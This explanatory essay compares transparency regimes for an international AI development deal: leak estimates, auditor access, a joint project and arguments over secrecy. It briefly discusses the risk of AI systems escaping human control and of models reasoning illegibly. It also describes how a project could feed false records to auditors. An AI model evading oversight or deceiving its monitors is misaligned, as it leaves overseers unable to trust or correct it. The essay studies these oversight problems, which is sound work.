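Under the second regime, "filtered transparency", the researchers work inside a physical boundary with the computers. American and Chinese auditors work there too, with enough access to check compliance with the deal and judge the safety cases. Finished weights go to the service centres, and auditors' reports can leave once both governments have approved them, perhaps with redactions. The researchers also come and go, and the group expects most leaks of methods to come from what they remember. How well outsiders could judge a safety case would depend on how much was redacted. If very little was, the public might see nearly as much as under total transparency.

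Under "algorithmic security", the third regime, researchers and auditors live at the data centre and can neither leave nor send messages. Reports stay inside too, because someone could hide pieces of the weights in them. Only finished weights go out, and only to the service centres, so nobody outside can judge a safety case.

RAND's highest security level for algorithmic secrets is similar. It includes living quarters on site, restrictions on travel, a ban on remote work, and a rule that nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was needed and would be very costly, but they disagreed over whether a given organisation's secrets were worth the disruption. RAND also notes that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a theft from a service centre could expose some of what a sealed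 laboratory was meant to protect.

The fourth regime bans AI research that needs a lot of computing, so there would be no new methods to leak and no new safety cases to judge. Inspectors could enforce it by checking declared chips and visiting sites, without seeing what the computers hold. In the scenario, such a ban lasts about six months in 2029. The project would still have to guard its existing weights and methods. It could keep running its finished models, but it would no longer be a development project. A hidden programme would also become more dangerous. One with 100,000 chips would probably fall behind rivals that were still building, but it could catch up with rivals that had stopped.

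### The leak estimates

The AI Futures Project estimated how much algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) would leak under each of the first three regimes. The last column of the table illustrates what the leaks might be worth.

| Regime | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Value to a thief of two years' leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | As good as 4.4 times as many chips |
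| Filtered transparency | About 47% | As good as 2.8 times as many chips |
| Algorithmic security | About 14% | As good as 1.4 times as many chips |

The illustration uses RAND's figure for past progress in language models, which is that better methods roughly tripled what a developer could do with the same computing each year. Two years of progress would therefore be worth nine times as many chips. If the leaked share applies to the rate of improvement, a thief gains a factor of

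3^(2 × share)

With a share of 0.67, this comes to about 4.4. The plan would deliberately slow the search for new methods, so the real gains should be smaller.

The group calls its estimates very rough, says its members are not security experts, and would welcome forecasts from people who are. The estimates depend mainly on what future progress will consist of. Anyone can copy a new model architecture after reading about it. Other progress comes from huge collections of training tasks, or from methods that work only with particular hardware or at great scale, and these are harder to pass on. The group therefore estimates that about a third of the progress would stay within the companies even if they published nearly everything else.

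By these estimates, moving from filtered reports to full publication raises the share of progress that leaks by 20 percentage points, less than the 33 points added by moving from a sealed laboratory to one whose researchers go home. A project that let its staff live normal lives would already be losing nearly half of its progress, so by not publishing it would give up the benefits of openness to protect only the rest. This argument depends on the estimates, which leave out how quickly the methods would leak. A published method reaches rivals the same day, while one that leaks after three years may be obsolete by then.

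Whether the leaks matter also depends on how many chips the thief has. The scenario assumes a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. Two years of published methods would make the covert chips equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, still a small fraction of what the open projects have. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, summarise his view as being that about 99 per cent of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that states could declare.

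A joint project that left out a major power would face a larger rival. If the excluded state openly owned 20 million chips, for example, the same published methods would let it do as much with them as it could otherwise do with 88 million.

### One project in place of many companies

Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments monitor companies that neither of them owns, whereas the members of a joint project would own what they monitored. The group concedes that even total transparency might not prevent secret loyalties if the two governments colluded to hide them. The members of a joint project would already be working together, and might all prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet. Publication would therefore matter more, because only the public would have no share in the project.

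As Forethought warned, a single project leaves fewer skilled outsiders with a motive to expose malpractice. The plan relies partly on rival companies to do this, so a joint project with no competitors would have to find critics elsewhere. Member governments could fund independent research groups and give them computing time inside the project, but those groups would then depend on the governments they were meant to criticise.

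The members could require publication of the project's research in the founding agreement, which would be simpler than forcing several companies to publish secrets they already own. A company that contributed its existing methods would presumably want compensation. Publication would also keep members from having privileged access to the methods, so none could gain much by leaving with them, though the weights would still be worth stealing.

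The drawbacks of publishing the project's research depend on who joins. If both the United States and China were members, publication would mainly help non-members and any secret programme that a member ran outside the project. If a group of Western states formed the project to stay ahead of China, publication would give away much of their lead.

Kokotajlo would probably object to the joint project itself. In the interview he said that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what they were doing, with no single world regulator.

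### What outside readers could catch

The group favors openness mainly because officials will otherwise make bad decisions. Governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, which training methods to ban, and whether a safety case is good enough. If the evidence is secret, the only technical experts who have seen it will be employees of the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Showing it to academics and rival companies would help, but officials would choose the experts, and the companies might all be biased against strict rules. If everyone could read the evidence, an outsider no official would have thought to consult could find a mistake. Judges could also assess a dispute between a company and its regulator without taking either side's word for the facts.

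In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher describes leading a months-long study of AI companies. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to the risk that AI systems would escape human control. They could ask whether a company used a particular risky design, but not for a detailed description of how it trained its models. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A friend of the researcher compared the study to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether he knew of any unlocked doors.

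For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the companies finished their redactions and the evaluators could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. This is one insider's account, and METR would benefit from better access, but it suggests that confidentiality can make honest evaluators worse at their job as well as less believable.

Openness would also change which research is worth doing. Many researchers think models are safer because they currently reason in words people can read. Each company still has a reason to study models that reason in ways people can't follow, because such a model might perform better and a competitor might build it first. If every company had to publish its methods, the first to succeed would gain little, and the others would know about the work in advance. Under filtered transparency, a company could keep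 the advantage, so it would also have a motive to persuade the auditors that the new design was safe. A joint project with no rivals would benefit less from openness in this respect, unless its members were running competing programmes at home.

Public access to the research would also make cheating harder. A project that wanted to hide a forbidden training run from ten auditors could learn how they worked and prepare false records that would pass their checks. It could hardly do the same for thousands of strangers, because each could run a different analysis.

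The group expects openness to limit abuses of power for similar reasons. If a regulator punished a company for political reasons, or a company falsely claimed this had happened, the public could examine the evidence. Auditors might miss a political bias in a model because they were busy, or ignore it because their government shared it.

### Covert projects, safety for show and politics

The main drawback is that anyone running a secret programme gets the methods without having to develop them. The group accepts this and would respond by creating fewer new methods that others could copy. Regulators would steer companies towards progress that comes from more computing or from improvements that are hard to copy.

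A critic in an online discussion of the plan thought this missed the greatest danger. Researchers might discover a learning method so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published it, limits on large data centres would no longer help, and tens of thousands of people might be able to use it. The critic wanted governments to treat such knowledge like nuclear weapons research, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading it. The critic also wanted American and Chinese officials to be constantly present in each other's laboratories.

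Another participant pointed out that both governments would then have the dangerous method, and either could use it in secret. The critic agreed that this would be very bad but thought any delay was worth having. A defender of the plan was open to stricter limits but worried that restricting what researchers may say would make the public worse at judging the risks. Much of the dispute depends on whether a breakthrough would still need a large data centre. If so, monitors can publish a lot and control the chips. Otherwise, publication could be a disaster, which the critic's clearances might only postpone.

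Publication is also permanent. One of the plan's principles is that participants should be able to undo what they have built if the deal collapses, for example by destroying data centres added after signing, but they could not take back published methods. A reader of the plan worried that after a collapse, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence where only one or two could have before. The group replied that by 2040 better detection methods should make everyone confident that no covert project exists. That does not address open rivals, who would all have read the same research.

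The group also admits that total transparency could discourage useful work. A company that tested its models for misbehaviour would have to show everyone the results, so it might choose tests that made it look good. Filtered transparency would let it share bad results with fewer people. A joint project would face the same pressure, because its members' voters would read the results. It could reduce the problem by committing to a list of tests before anyone knew the outcome.

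Planned Obsolescence supports total transparency but expects resistance from the leading companies and much of the American executive branch. It says the policy would force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as one in which America makes only good choices, and the plan's creators give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. The METR researcher expects a more limited system of outside auditors instead, and thinks it could achieve a lot.

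### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the methods

Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their methods as closely as their weights, and to start with the methods. When he wrote in 2024, the models he most feared losing did not exist yet, but he thought researchers were already working out how to build them. A thief who took those methods would not need to steal the eventual weights. He expected the next important advances to come from new ways of training, because developers would run out of human writing to train on. He thought Chinese developers would be stuck without those advances, however many chips they had.

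He compared the leaks with American controls on chip exports, which cost American investors a great deal and perhaps tripled the price of computing for Chinese laboratories. He argued that leaked methods were meanwhile giving those laboratories back a threefold advantage.

He also argued that secrecy would make development safer, because a developer with a lead of one or two years could slow down at the most dangerous stage, while one with a lead of a month or two would have to race. He answered the objection that secrecy slows research by saying that no single company wants to lose 10 per cent of its speed, but the country does better if they all accept the loss. America would then keep an advantage from the remaining 90 per cent, instead of losing all of it to theft. He thought companies could not manage this alone, because only a government can vet staff thoroughly and threaten them with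 prison for leaking.

The evidence since then is mixed. RAND cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models reportedly matched leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. New methods were part of the reason, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that methods can make up for a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek developed some of those methods itself, and secrecy in California could not have prevented that. Aschenbrenner also warned that crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but his forecast is hard to judge because a successful theft may leave no public trace.

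Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both want more time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner would get it by staying ahead of China, which requires secrecy, while Kokotajlo would make a deal with China, which requires each side to see what the other is doing. A joint project that includes its main rival has already made such a deal, so it has less reason to hide its methods. Aschenbrenner's argument would be much harder to dismiss for a project that excludes its main rival.

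### Auditors who cannot leave

A sealed laboratory could still have excellent auditors who read every record, question every researcher, and judge the safety case with more evidence than any inspector in the earlier examples had. But the AI Futures Project describes this regime as something like "handing off trust" to the auditors, because too little information gets out for outsiders to exercise meaningful oversight.

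Suppose the auditors may send only one word each month, "compliant" or "violation". The members think there is a 20 per cent chance that the project is breaking a rule. Competent, honest auditors would catch 95 per cent of violations and never raise a false alarm. After hearing "compliant", the members should put the chance of a violation at about 1.2 per cent.

If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the project has captured or deceived the auditors, who would then send "compliant" whatever happened, a "compliant" report leaves a 7.7 per cent chance of a violation. Even if auditors who were neither captured nor deceived detected every violation, that chance would fall only to 7 per cent. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the auditors have been captured or deceived, and giving them better access does almost nothing to reduce it.

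Members would normally deal with such doubts by questioning the auditors, reading their evidence or asking another expert, but they can't do any of this if the auditors can't speak freely. They could replace the team, but they would have no evidence for deciding whether to. The auditors would also have nobody new to test their reasoning on. METR experienced a milder version of this in its first exercise with a tester embedded in a company. The exercise involved just one employee, who spent three weeks hiding how it was going from his own manager. However, he could go home, and METR could compare notes with others later.

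The project could admit several teams from governments that distrust one another and let each send its own signal. If three teams each had a 30 per cent chance of being captured or deceived, independently of the others, three "compliant" signals would leave less than a 1 per cent chance of a violation. Living together for years would make the teams less independent. They would hear the same explanations from the same researchers, and they might come to trust one another more than their own governments.

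A fixed term for auditors would help only if the members knew how long the secrets would matter. RAND says that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years, and nobody can be sure in advance which will last. Auditors who leave while the methods are still useful take that knowledge home with them. If they stay until the methods are obsolete, they may report a violation years too late to stop it.
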